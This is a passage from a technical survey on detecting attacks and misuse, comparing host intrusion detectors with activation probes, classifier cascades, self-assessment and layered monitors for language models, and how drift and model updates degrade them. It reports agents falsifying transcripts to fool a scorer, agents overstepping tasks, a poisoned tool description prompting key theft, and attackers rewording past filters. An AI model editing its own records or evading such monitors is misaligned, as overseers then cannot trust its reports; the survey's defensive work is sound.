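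HOLMES starts with expert-written rules for typical steps in each stage. One rule might match a program that runs a file from the internet, and another might match a program that sends out confidential data. A single match is weak evidence of an attack, because harmless programs do such things daily. HOLMES therefore connects two matches only if data or control could have flowed from one to the other. To limit dependency explosion, it also ignores a link if an attacker would have had to take over too many separate programs for that flow to be part of the attack.

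The connected matches form a small graph of steps. HOLMES gives each matched stage a severity, counts each unmatched stage as 1, and multiplies the values. If the invoice attack has a severity of 6 for getting in, 6 for its startup script and 8 for sending out the passwords, its score is 288. An isolated suspicious transfer with a severity of 10 scores only 10. HOLMES also gives later stages more weight, which this example leaves out. The analyst receives one case with three named steps instead of three alerts from different times of day.

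Multiplying the scores gives more weight to attacks that leave evidence in several stages, much as Kairos gives more weight to surprises in linked time windows. HOLMES's result is easier to read than Kairos's because every node has a meaning, such as "sent out confidential data". However, experts must write the rules, and any step that no rule covers will be missing from the case.

### Short attack graphs and the quality of attribution

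Jiang and colleagues state that Orthrus aims for quality of attribution, which is how easily an analyst can get from an alert to an attack's cause and extent. It therefore traces causes and effects from only a few high-scoring nodes and gives the analyst a short graph with an entry point, the attacker's programs and the things they touched.

Precision and recall do not measure this quality. Imagine an attack with 50 malicious nodes and two detectors:

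| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes reported | 6 | 60 |
| Malicious nodes among them | 6 | 45 |
| Precision | 100% | 75% |
| Recall | 12% | 90% |
| F1 score | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Form of the report | one path from entry to theft | unconnected list |

Detector B has a far higher F1 score than detector A, but an analyst who needs five minutes to trace each unconnected node would spend five hours on its report. The path from detector A takes half an hour at most and already contains the entry point, from which the analyst can trace forward to find much of what detector A missed. Better detection of single nodes can therefore slow an investigation if the detector reports its extra findings as a longer list.

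Detector B's output would still be useful to a team that has to clean every infected file, so neither detector is better for every purpose. There is also no standard measure of attribution quality. A developer can count the nodes an analyst must read or check whether the report includes the entry point, but the most direct measure is how long real analysts take to reach a correct verdict.

### Sending suspicious cases to a second detector

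NoDoze, HOLMES and Orthrus all depend on a causal record. Developers of language models have mostly used cascades instead to reduce analysts' workload. In the simplest cascade, only the second detector, which uses more compute, can block a request or alert a person, so many false alarms from the first are tolerable.

The average cost per item is

cost = c₁ + e · c₂

where *c₁* and *c₂* are the costs of the two stages and *e* is the share of items that go on to the second. Cunningham and colleagues first tried this with two text classifiers, one about a third as expensive as the other. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks that red teams had already recorded. About 10% of traffic then went on to the second stage. If the larger classifier costs 1 per exchange, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that.

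This version used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier system, in which one classifier read everything. The cascade accounts for only part of the saving, because updating the second-stage model had already cut compute by a factor of three. Protection seems not to have suffered. Red teams found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts against the cascade and two in 226,000 against the single classifier, about nine per million in both cases. With counts this small, one system could still be considerably weaker than the other.

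The formula also explains why probes save so much compute. A probe uses almost none, so putting one in the first stage removes the largest part of the total. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a probe screens all traffic, and the second stage averages the scores of a probe and a text classifier. This system used less than a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier and an eighth of that of the cascade without probes.

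The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 of every million exchanges. The previous generation of classifiers flagged 0.38%, or 3,800 per million. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no red-teamer found a single method that made the model answer all eight test questions about weapons in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

Kramár and colleagues use a cascade with two thresholds at Google DeepMind. If *p* is the probe's score, the rule is:

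| Probe's score | Verdict |
|---|---|
| p ≤ τ₁ | harmless |
| τ₁ < p < τ₂ | whatever the text monitor decides |
| p ≥ τ₂ | harmful |

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, a request that scores 0.05 passes, one that scores 0.95 immediately counts as harmful, and one that scores 0.6 goes to the text monitor, which handles only the scores between the thresholds. Anthropic's design is equivalent to setting the upper threshold, τ₂, above every possible score, so the probe never blocks a request alone. The two-threshold rule uses less compute than Anthropic's design, but no second detector corrects the probe when it scores a harmless request above τ₂.

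In Kramár and colleagues' test, about 8% of cases went to the text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model. They found that a cascade could make fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably come from different settings, because if all cases were equally long, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. One fiftieth of the cost would pay for only 2% of cases.

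### When a second stage helps

A second detection stage may remove far fewer false alarms if it reacts to the same features as the first. Suppose a service has 10,000 harmless sessions and 100 harmful ones, and the first stage flags 10% of the harmless sessions and 95% of the harmful ones. The second stage then receives 1,000 harmless sessions and 95 harmful ones. If it correctly clears 98% of the harmless sessions, only 20 false alarms remain. If it reacts to the same features as the first stage, such as any mention of password cracking, it might clear only 30% and leave 700.

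A cascade like this can never catch more attacks than its first stage does. The five harmful sessions that the first stage missed never reach the second stage, which will also wrongly clear some of the other 95.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's auto mode, in which classifiers replace most of the requests for approval, provide real figures for both effects:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
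|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from real traffic) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of an agent overstepping its task missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms, so it evidently classified harmless actions very differently from the first. But it also dismissed about one in nine of the real cases that the first stage had caught. With only 52 such cases, the true share could be much lower or higher. This tradeoff is defensible for a tool that interrupts programmers all day, but it might not be for an agent with access to a bank's payment system.

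Anthropic also tried to keep the classifier from repeating the agent's mistakes. The classifier sees the agent's actions but not the agent's messages, because the same reasoning that led the agent to a bad action could lead the classifier to approve it. Similarly, an analyst investigating a host trusts the kernel's record over a suspicious program's own log.

Operators can't learn from their alerts what the first stage missed, so they have to sample unflagged sessions and examine them with a more accurate method. If harm is rare, a random sample will contain hardly any, so it makes sense to sample more heavily from sessions that scored just below the threshold.

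### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI has extended the cascade to cover the investigation as well. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own agents for misbehaviour and unauthorised actions. The system has four automated layers before a person responds:

- **Layer 0:** activation probes
- **Layer 1:** a model that reviews the activity
- **Layer 2:** an investigative agent
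- **Layer 3:** an automated investigation
- **Human response**

The step from layer 1 to layer 2 matters most for attribution. A reviewer judges the material it is given, while an investigating agent can in principle fetch more, as the analyst does in questions 2 to 4 of the invoice example. It could check which tool the monitored agent called next, whether that agent had permission, and whether other agents did the same thing that day. A person who receives the case after this search can start with question 6.

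Each automated layer may also dismiss a real case. If four layers each forwarded 95% of the harmful cases they received, people would see only 81% of the original cases. OpenAI checks its monitors in three ways: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. The audits are especially important because recorded incidents are biased towards misbehaviour that somebody has already noticed.

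The human response can also fail. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders correctly traced a network scan to the agents but underestimated what it meant.

### Asking the model to assess itself

Anthropic's newest method drops the cheap first stage altogether. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how the company adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses and has Claude judge the conversation it has just had. The resulting assessment has five parts:

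- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- one sentence on what led to the assessment

This takes little extra compute because the serving software still holds the conversation's intermediate results in memory, so the model has to process only the instruction and write a few tokens. The increase is under 2%, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic's first classifiers against jailbreaks, which read each conversation separately, added 23%.

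On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't reflect harm that both models missed. Self-assessment also works better in larger models. In a comparison of four model sizes reported by 凤凰网, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same false-positive rate. Leaving all examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data hardly reduced the share of such cases that Claude caught, which suggests that self-assessment depends less on a fixed list of harms than separate classifiers trained for each harm would.

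Even a false-positive rate of 1% would produce more flags than analysts could read one by one. Each night, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation and sends its safety staff the accounts with several serious flags in a day. Grouping helps a great deal if errors are independent. An account with 20 harmless conversations a day would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag, but only a 0.1% chance of three or more. Errors within one account are rarely independent, though. A company that tests other companies' defences would collect flags every day because its legitimate work resembles an attack, just as a weekly network scan repeatedly triggers security alerts.

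The main objection to self-assessment is that the same error can affect both the model's behavior and its assessment of that behavior. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a separate moderation model is at least isolated from the prompt that persuaded the main model to cooperate. Self-assessment relies on the same weights to detect the manipulation with that prompt still in context. Auto mode hides the agent's words from its classifier to avoid this problem.

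Since June, Anthropic has used self-assessment to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified, so the errors of self-assessment do differ from theirs in practice. In one case, 凤凰网 reports, it linked a single customer to more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. As a live filter, it lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because blocked attackers can see what triggered the block and try another wording. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, where attackers get no such feedback. Used this way, it can help find persistent abusers, but probes and fast classifiers still have to stop harmful answers in time.

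### What a probe alert leaves out

For an analyst, the best thing about a self-assessment may be its sentence of explanation. A probe has nothing comparable:

| Question | Host alert with a provenance graph | Probe alert |
|---|---|---|
| How suspicious is it? | a score | a score |
| Where did it happen? | a process, a file and a time | a token or a passage |
| What caused it? | a path back to the entry point | no information |
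| What did it affect? | a path forward to files and connections | no information |

Even a probe's ability to locate harmful content depends on how it was trained. With one label per session, every part of a harmful session counts as harmful, including the greeting and an hour of routine debugging. The probe can then do well in training by recognising the kind of session, without scoring the harmful request above the text around it. Labels for individual chunks train the probe to score the request higher, which probably explains why they made Reflection AI's probe so much better at locating harmful requests.

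The probe trained on labels for whole sessions was slightly better at detecting harmful sessions but much worse at pointing analysts to the harm. A developer who compared the two probes only on sessions would have picked it, which is the same problem as in the comparison of detectors A and B. That choice would slow analysts down, because reading a typical conversation from Reflection AI's data takes about an hour if the text is ordinary prose, while reading one chunk takes a few minutes.

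An alert can mark the correct position and still be far from the cause. In the directory example, a poisoned tool description made an agent open the user's private key. A probe might fire just before the agent calls ReadFile, but the planted text is thousands of tokens earlier, at the start of the session.

The software around the agent can supply much of what is missing. An analyst can trace the flagged token to its turn and the tool call the agent made in that turn, then follow the log forward to every file and message the call affected. To work backwards, the analyst could rank possible causes using attention weights or deletion tests. A cascade leaves few enough cases to make these methods practical. Nobody seems to have built and tested such a chain from probe alert to attack summary.

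Some harm also does not occur at a single position. In September 2026 Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from session to session. Each request might look harmless alone. The company's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards look for patterns across requests and collect them into a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). HOLMES does something similar with events on a host.

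A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, to protect confidential data. The conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, and nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read them. The customer's analysts have to find the matching conversations and work out what happened, so the quality of attribution depends heavily on how well the customer has organised its logs.

### Investigating without a causal record

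The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of how much work an investigation takes without a short attack graph. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and the remains of a message board in 1.2 million file fragments.

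No team could read that much, so METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use, or about $300 per transcript, and had its limit raised from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. METR said its AI investigators were often unreliable. An investigating agent like the one in OpenAI's layer 2 can save a lot of reading, but people still need to check its conclusions against the original records.

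Those records were not fully reliable either. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and looked for ways to edit them. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better-hidden attempts. He adds that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations, and that the investigators could not query the main model involved. Henry sees this as a case for reading models' internals, and activations would have been harder to forge than a text file. But the investigators still needed logs from outside the model that the agents could not edit, because 1,300 sets of probe scores would not have explained how the agents moved from one system to the next.

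Detectors for AI models, like those for hosts, should reduce the work left for analysts, and cascades already do part of this. Ranking and grouping alerts by their causal history works only where the software around the agent records that history, because a probe's alert doesn't include it.

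## When normal behaviour changes

A detector's training data and its threshold both come from the past, so they work only as long as new activity resembles old activity. Drift can break this resemblance in three places:

| What changes | Host example | Model example |
|---|---|---|
| The workload | an employee joins online meetings and starts downloading hundreds of images | users who asked short questions begin to paste in whole code repositories |
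| The monitored system | an update makes the mail program start a new helper process | the developer fine-tunes the model |
| The place where the detector runs | a company trains a detector on one computer and installs it on another | a developer reuses one model's probe on a different model |

On a host, the workload and the system often change together, since new software also changes how the host is used. A released model keeps the same weights until its developer replaces it, so changes in its workload are easier to tell apart from changes in the model itself.

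### Moving a host detector to another machine

A company with thousands of computers would like to train one detector and install it on all of them. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with data from two enterprise security services, one with about 5,000 Windows users and one with about 10,000 Linux users. They ran five provenance-based detectors (Kairos, Orthrus, Magic, Flash and NodLink) with their published settings.

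For a controlled comparison, they recorded a clean Windows machine and a clean Linux machine during normal start-up, then attacked each with malware that installed a backdoor. They also recorded a real user's Windows machine. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the five detectors.

| Training data | Test machine | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| the same Windows machine | clean Windows | 0.867 |
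| a real user's Windows machine | clean Windows | 0.599 |
| the clean Linux machine | clean Windows | 0.486 |
| the same Linux machine | clean Linux | 0.506 |
| the clean Windows machine | clean Linux | 0.642 |

Training on another Windows host lowered performance by an average of 26.77 percentage points, and training on Linux lowered it by 38.03. Like the attacker, the real user had connected to networks and downloaded files, so the attack stood out less against that user's activity.

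The platform figure covers only the move from Linux to Windows. When detectors moved from Windows to Linux, the average rose by almost 14 points. The Linux recording consisted mostly of processes starting and ending, while the Windows recording was more varied and helped some detectors learn normal activity better. Variety in the training data can therefore matter more than a matching platform. However, each platform had only one attack and one test machine, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate for other companies.

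The averages also hide large differences. Across Windows hosts, NodLink improved slightly, from 0.784 to 0.808, while Flash fell from 0.900 to 0.263. At that score, Flash usually ranked harmless nodes above malicious ones. Flash reached 0.934 when moved from Windows to Linux, but at its preset threshold it caught only 0.3% of the malicious nodes.

### False alarms without an attacker

Xiao and colleagues also picked a Windows machine on which unfamiliar processes appeared every day. They trained the detectors on one day's activity and ran them on the following week, which contained no attack. Magic, Flash and NodLink each had a false-positive rate above 23%. Kairos stayed below 12% and Orthrus below 1%, but Orthrus flags very little. It had caught 1 of 44 malicious nodes on the clean Windows machine.

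One day is a short training period, so a longer one would probably have helped. It would not have removed all three causes that the researchers found:

- **Sparse activity** occurs in the training data but is rare. A Windows system process ran more than 2,000 different scripts to collect hardware information, and the detectors flagged the scripts. Sparse activity caused about half of the false alarms from Magic and Flash.
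- **Unknown activity** does not occur in the training data at all. The user downloaded many images during an online meeting, for example, which connected one process to an unusual number of files and addresses.
- **Semantic change** means new file names, command lines or network addresses for familiar behaviour. It caused most of NodLink's false alarms, because NodLink relies heavily on such text.

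Only unknown activity and semantic change are drift. Retraining on last week's data may not help much with sparse activity, because that activity was already in the training data.

The researchers' remedy works on the alerts instead of the detector. It describes each process by the files, addresses and other processes that it used, with one number per object:

xᵢ = (times the process used object i) · ln(N / nᵢ)

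Here *N* is the number of processes and *nᵢ* is the number that used object *i*. With 1,000 processes, one use of a library that 990 of them share counts for 0.01, while one use of a file that only four of them touched counts for 5.5. A clustering algorithm then groups processes with similar weighted counts, and the system dismisses every group of more than 20 processes as harmless repetition.

This cut NodLink's false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. There were about a third as many groups as false alarms, so an analyst who checks one process per group saves about two thirds of the work. However, Xiao and colleagues tested the filter only on NodLink and did not check how many attacks it would dismiss. It could dismiss some, because some attacks repeat themselves. In a cryptocurrency-mining attack that they recorded, 112 malicious entities accounted for more than 27,000 of the nodes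 that NodLink correctly flagged. An analyst who checks one process from each group would still see such an attack, but one who dismisses large groups unread might miss it.

### Learning new behaviour without learning the attack

The obvious answer to drift is to keep retraining. The difficulty is that an anomaly detector has no way to tell a harmless novelty from a harmful one that nobody has noticed. Suppose a detector tracks how regularly an event occurs with

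pₜ = (1 − a) · pₜ₋₁ + a · xₜ

where *xₜ* is 1 on days when the event occurs and 0 on other days, and *a* sets how fast the detector learns. It treats an event as normal once *p* exceeds 0.2. If *a* is 0.1, a new backup program that runs daily becomes normal on its third day. If *a* is 0.01, this takes until day 23, and analysts have to dismiss the same alarm for three weeks. But process 4388, which the invoice attacker's script starts every morning, becomes normal on exactly the same schedule. Any setting that spares the analysts also helps the attacker.

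The dilemma is worst when the attacker arrives before the detector, which then has no clean period to learn from. Xiao and colleagues found an intruder who had been stealing information from a Windows machine since before anyone installed a detector. They trained the five detectors on four days of that machine's logs, which included the attack, and tested them on one more day. Four scored between 0.42 and 0.54, about the same as guessing. NodLink scored 0.94, because the attack made up so little of the training data that it still looked unusual.

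They then trained the detectors on the clean Windows machine instead. NodLink's score fell to 0.55, and the average across all five detectors fell from 0.57 to 0.53, so clean data from a different machine was no better than contaminated data from the machine being monitored. The exact scores mean little because the malicious activity comprised only 16 nodes, but the result fits the losses in the portability test.

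### What it costs to update a host's baseline

An operator can retrain the detector at fixed intervals on recent logs, after removing whatever analysts have confirmed as malicious. Between retrainings, analysts can add harmless programs to an allowlist. A more cautious operator holds new logs back for a few weeks before training on them. This leaves time to discover attacks and remove them from the logs, but it causes more false alarms in the meantime.

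Training time depends heavily on the detector. Flash, the fastest of the five, took 34 seconds to train on a graph of about a million elements with one data-centre GPU, not counting the time to build the graph. For 15,000 machines with graphs of that size, one round of retraining would take about six days on a single GPU, or one day on six. Some of the other detectors were orders of magnitude slower. Xiao and colleagues consider a separate detector on every host too resource-intensive to maintain, but a shared detector brings back the losses from moving a detector between machines.

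Most of the work of retraining may be human labour. Before each retraining, someone has to confirm that the logs contain no attacks, which is the task the company installed the detector to do. They also need new validation data to reset the threshold, because retraining changes the detector's scores.

An anomaly detector on activations would face this dilemma in full, but probes trained on labelled examples of harm partly avoid it. They do not learn that traffic is harmless merely because it is common, so an attacker cannot make misuse look normal just by repeating it. Attacks can still contaminate the training data if the people or models labelling recent conversations mark them as harmless.

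### Short training inputs and long real ones

Changes in workload affect probes as much as host detectors, and the best-documented case is a change in input length. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. They built the long prompts by placing a request before, after or between whole code repositories, and the harmless prompts among them averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged its scores across tokens missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones.

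As in the earlier 1,000-token example, ordinary tokens can outweigh a short harmful passage when scores are averaged, and the problem grows with input length. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score +6 each, all other tokens score −2, and the probe flags an input if its mean score is above 0. The mean for an input of *n* tokens is −2 + 400/*n*.

| Tokens in the input | Mean | Soft attention | Highest 10-token average |
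|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +2.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 1,000 | −1.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| 100,000 | −2.0 | +2.8 | +6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | −2.0 | −1.0 | +6.0 |

The mean already misses the passage at 1,000 tokens. Soft attention, the weighted average in an attention probe, can detect it in longer texts. In the example, it gives each harmful token a weight of e⁸, or about 3,000, and each harmless token a weight of 1. But at a million tokens, the harmless tokens together outweigh the harmful ones by nearly seven to one.

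Soft attention can also overtrigger, because the weights are exponential. If one harmless token among a million scores +6 and gets a weight of e¹⁵ (about 3.3 million), it outweighs all the others together and raises the combined score to +4.1. Such a token is unlikely in a short input but much more likely in a very long one. Kramár and colleagues say they replaced soft attention because it overtriggers. In their published results, however, the attention probe undertriggered, flagging none of the long harmless inputs but missing 88% of the long attacks.

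Their first replacement, MultiMax, takes maxima instead of averages:

f = Σ over heads h of maxⱼ (v_h · yⱼ)

A small network first turns the activation of token *j* into *yⱼ*. Each head has its own learned vector *v_h* and contributes only its highest-scoring token, so harmless text cannot dilute the result. However, because each head takes a maximum, one harmless outlier can cause a false alarm.

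Windowed attention is a compromise. It computes the attention-weighted average within each run of 10 neighbouring tokens,

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, over the last 10 tokens up to t

and takes the highest of these averages. Here *vⱼ* is a token's score and *αⱼ* is its weight. Text outside the window has no influence on an average, and one odd token has less influence than in MultiMax unless its weight is much larger than its neighbours'.

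| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Soft attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Windowed attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Soft attention, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A probe with windowed attention performed nearly as well as one trained on long inputs. It needed no long training data, which would have made training 22 times as expensive. Windowed attention did not solve the problems caused by other changes in workload, and the probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories.

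Dilution may not be the only reason that long inputs cause problems. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) used probes that read only the last token of the input, so there was no averaging across tokens to dilute the signal. After training on short texts, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 at finding planted instructions in 4,000-token documents, while a simple word-count classifier reached 0.84. The paper did not establish the cause, but the last token's activation may retain less about a passage much earlier in the document. If so, no pooling rule could fix the problem.

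### Noticing drift without labels

Kramár and colleagues knew in advance that long inputs would come. An operator who does not know what will change can at least watch the detector's scores, which requires no labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on four classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. His monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of reference scores, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

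D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

*F(x)* is the share of scores at or below *x*. If 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.5 but only 70% of the recent ones are, then *D* is at least 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold that Leong set from 50 harmless streams.

Each of 800 test streams contained 500 harmless prompts and then 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased requests for harm, published jailbreaks, or harmful prompts rewritten in Singlish. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a parallel stream without any change stayed quiet. By this standard the monitor succeeded in 694 streams, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800, so the other 106 failed because an alarm came before the change or in the parallel stream.

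With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of 40 prompts after the change. The delay ranged from 24 prompts for one classifier on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on Singlish. The monitor raised false alarms in 2.0 to 9.5% of harmless 500-prompt streams, depending on the classifier. At those rates, a service with 100,000 prompts a day would get roughly 4 to 19 false alarms daily. The real number could be higher, because the streams used to set the threshold overlapped with those used to test it.

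When Leong added harmless code, conversations and creative writing to the traffic, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Host detectors also need validation data from the machine they will protect.

These results show how fast the monitor detects a change in scores, but not whether it can detect a loss of accuracy. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would have set off the alarm. A harmless new workload can also set it off, and a new attack that the classifier scores as safe may leave the scores unchanged. The change must also be large. In a simulation where new prompts made up a constant share of the traffic, the monitor needed a share of 20% to detect the change four times out of five. Attacks usually make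 up a far smaller share of real traffic.

After an alarm, the operator also has to repair the classifier. Leong tried an automatic method that gives more weight to old calibration examples that resemble the new traffic, and widens the classifier's verdict to "uncertain" where necessary. It failed without warning for three of the four classifiers. Old and new inputs were so easy to tell apart that every old example got the same minimum weight, which left the calibration almost unchanged. Compressing the classifiers' internal vectors to 32 numbers fixed this for two of them on one kind of change.

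For long deployments, Leong recommends updating the reference scores with recent traffic. This keeps the reference current, but it brings back the retraining dilemma, because an attacker who increases harmful traffic slowly enough can make that traffic part of the reference.

### When the model itself changes

Between model releases, the activations a probe monitors are more stable than the activity a host detector monitors. The same text produces practically the same activations in March as in January, while a computer may have installed a dozen updates in that time. But a new model version, or a round of fine-tuning, can change every activation at once.

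*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) compared how several kinds of model update affect probes that are left unchanged. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, left most probes working. Fine-tuning often made them stale, and a method that fine-tunes a quantized model was especially damaging. Probes for private information degraded most, while probes for whether a model complies or refuses were comparatively stable. The study recommends rechecking every probe by default after fine-tuning.

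*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models (models not yet trained as assistants) to detect harmful requests. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's chat model, and a reasoning model fine-tuned on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. On the main test set, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

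This happened although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If the only change were a rotation by an angle θ, and both groups of prompts formed round clouds, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between them, which is 87% at 30 degrees. On the reasoning models the probes kept 88 to 98%, more than the angles predicted. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probes' weight vectors, and movement in those directions does not affect a probe.

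The thresholds fared worse than the rankings. A second set of prompts contained harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The probes flagged 29 to 42% of them on the base models and 38 to 68% on the reasoning models. A developer who checked only the AUROC after an update would have missed this.

The two studies need not conflict. Tsatsos tested only one property, harmful requests, and the other study found that staleness depends strongly on what a probe detects. Where the probe reads may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes from base models still worked on later versions when they read the tokens of a text, but worked less well at the position where the model forms its answer. A probe that reads the user's request may therefore keep working longer than one that reads the model's decision.

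A probe that still works also does not prove that the model still behaves safely. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measured how clearly harmful and harmless requests separate in the activations of 14 models, including some that people had altered to remove their safety training. In one altered version of Llama 3.1, the direction between the two groups had turned by about 73 degrees, far more than in Tsatsos's successors. In another, DarkIdol, the separation and direction were largely intact, yet the model complied with 97% of harmful requests. The sample is small and the measurements are noisy, but DarkIdol shows that a model can still represent harm after it has stopped refusing.

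### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

Moving a monitor between models that different companies trained separately is like moving an intrusion detector from Linux to Windows. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried transferring ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same length. The probes did no better than chance, because the same position in the activations has unrelated meanings in the two models.

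Their solution describes each input by its angles to a few hundred shared example texts, known as anchors:

r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, a_k)]

Two models may use different coordinates and still represent the same texts as similar. Anchored probes, which rely on these similarities, detected unsafe answers with an average AUROC of 0.864 on models they were not trained on, compared with 0.949 on the models they were trained on. On a second set of conversations, the figures were 0.836 and 0.875. The method was less reliable on some newer models. A probe trained on other models to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on that model scored about 0.785. Anchored probes also held up better than ordinary ones when the researchers fine-tuned the same model.

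Alpman and Altun translate the probe instead. They run 600 unlabelled sentences through both models and look for the rotation *R* that brings the activations *aᵢ* of the old model closest to the activations *bᵢ* of the new one:

minimise Σ ‖R·aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

The new probe's weights are then *R·w*. Across 30 pairs drawn from six models, this method preserved 94 to 99.5% of the AUROC above chance on three tests of what an input contains, and did better than Bakker and Louizos's.

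It worked less well when the label depended on the model's own behaviour. For predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, the AUROC of one kind of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62. This is partly because models give in to the user on different questions, so the correct label for one model is often wrong for another. This matters for reward hacking, where a developer wants to know what a particular model is doing.

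Their calibration test separates a change of model from a change of workload. They set a threshold for 5% false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts, then applied it to another collection of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The translated probe flagged 31% of these, and a probe trained on the new model flagged 27%, so most of the excess over 5% came from the new prompts rather than the new model. When the threshold was set on the right kind of harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to about 5%, and the translated probe caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for the probe trained on the new model.

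Developers seldom need these translations for their own models. Alpman and Altun point out that retraining is easy and usually better when the labelled texts still exist, because the developer only has to run them through the new version. Host owners can't do this, because they can't tell from the old system's log what the new system would have done.

Monitors for models need recalibrating when the workload changes, just as monitors for hosts do. Changes to the monitored system itself are easier to handle in a model, because its developer knows when they happen and can retest or retrain the probe on the old labelled texts before release.

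## Why test scores overstate performance in use

A detector can perform worse in use than in tests even when nothing has drifted, because its published score may never have measured what an operator needs. This problem is best documented for provenance-based detectors. Jiang and colleagues observed in 2025 that companies remained reluctant to adopt these detectors despite their near-perfect reported accuracy. Bilot and colleagues concluded that the detectors were not viable for practical deployment. Much of the gap between test scores and performance in use comes from how researchers counted alarms, chose which version of a detector to report, and produced the test data. Several of the same faults occur in tests of activation probes.

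### Which alarms count as correct

To score a detector, researchers need a list of the nodes that belong to the attack. A common shortcut is to label the known attack nodes and every node within two steps of them as malicious. In the invoice example, seven of the other nine nodes, including the browser and the desktop, are within two steps of process 4127. On a real machine, the desktop starts every program the employee opens, so all those programs would count as malicious too.

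Bilot and Pasquier describe two other shortcuts with a similar effect. Some researchers treat a whole batch of events as malicious because an attack took place during it, and others treat everything that descends from the attack's source as malicious. Bilot and Pasquier's team checked the DARPA recordings by hand and found 41 to 123 malicious nodes in each, whereas earlier work had labelled thousands.

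A long list of targets makes a detector look precise, because almost any alarm near the attack hits one. ThreaTrace, a detector from 2022 that flags individual nodes, reported a precision of 0.938 on the CADETS recording. Moon and colleagues left its 994 alarms unchanged and recounted them with two lists of attack nodes and two scoring rules:

| List of attack nodes | Exact matches only | With credit for neighbours |
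|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's own (12,852 nodes) | 7 of 994 (0.007) | 12,847 of 13,690 (0.938) |
| Orthrus's (46 nodes) | 9 of 994 (0.009) | 26 of 704 (0.037) |

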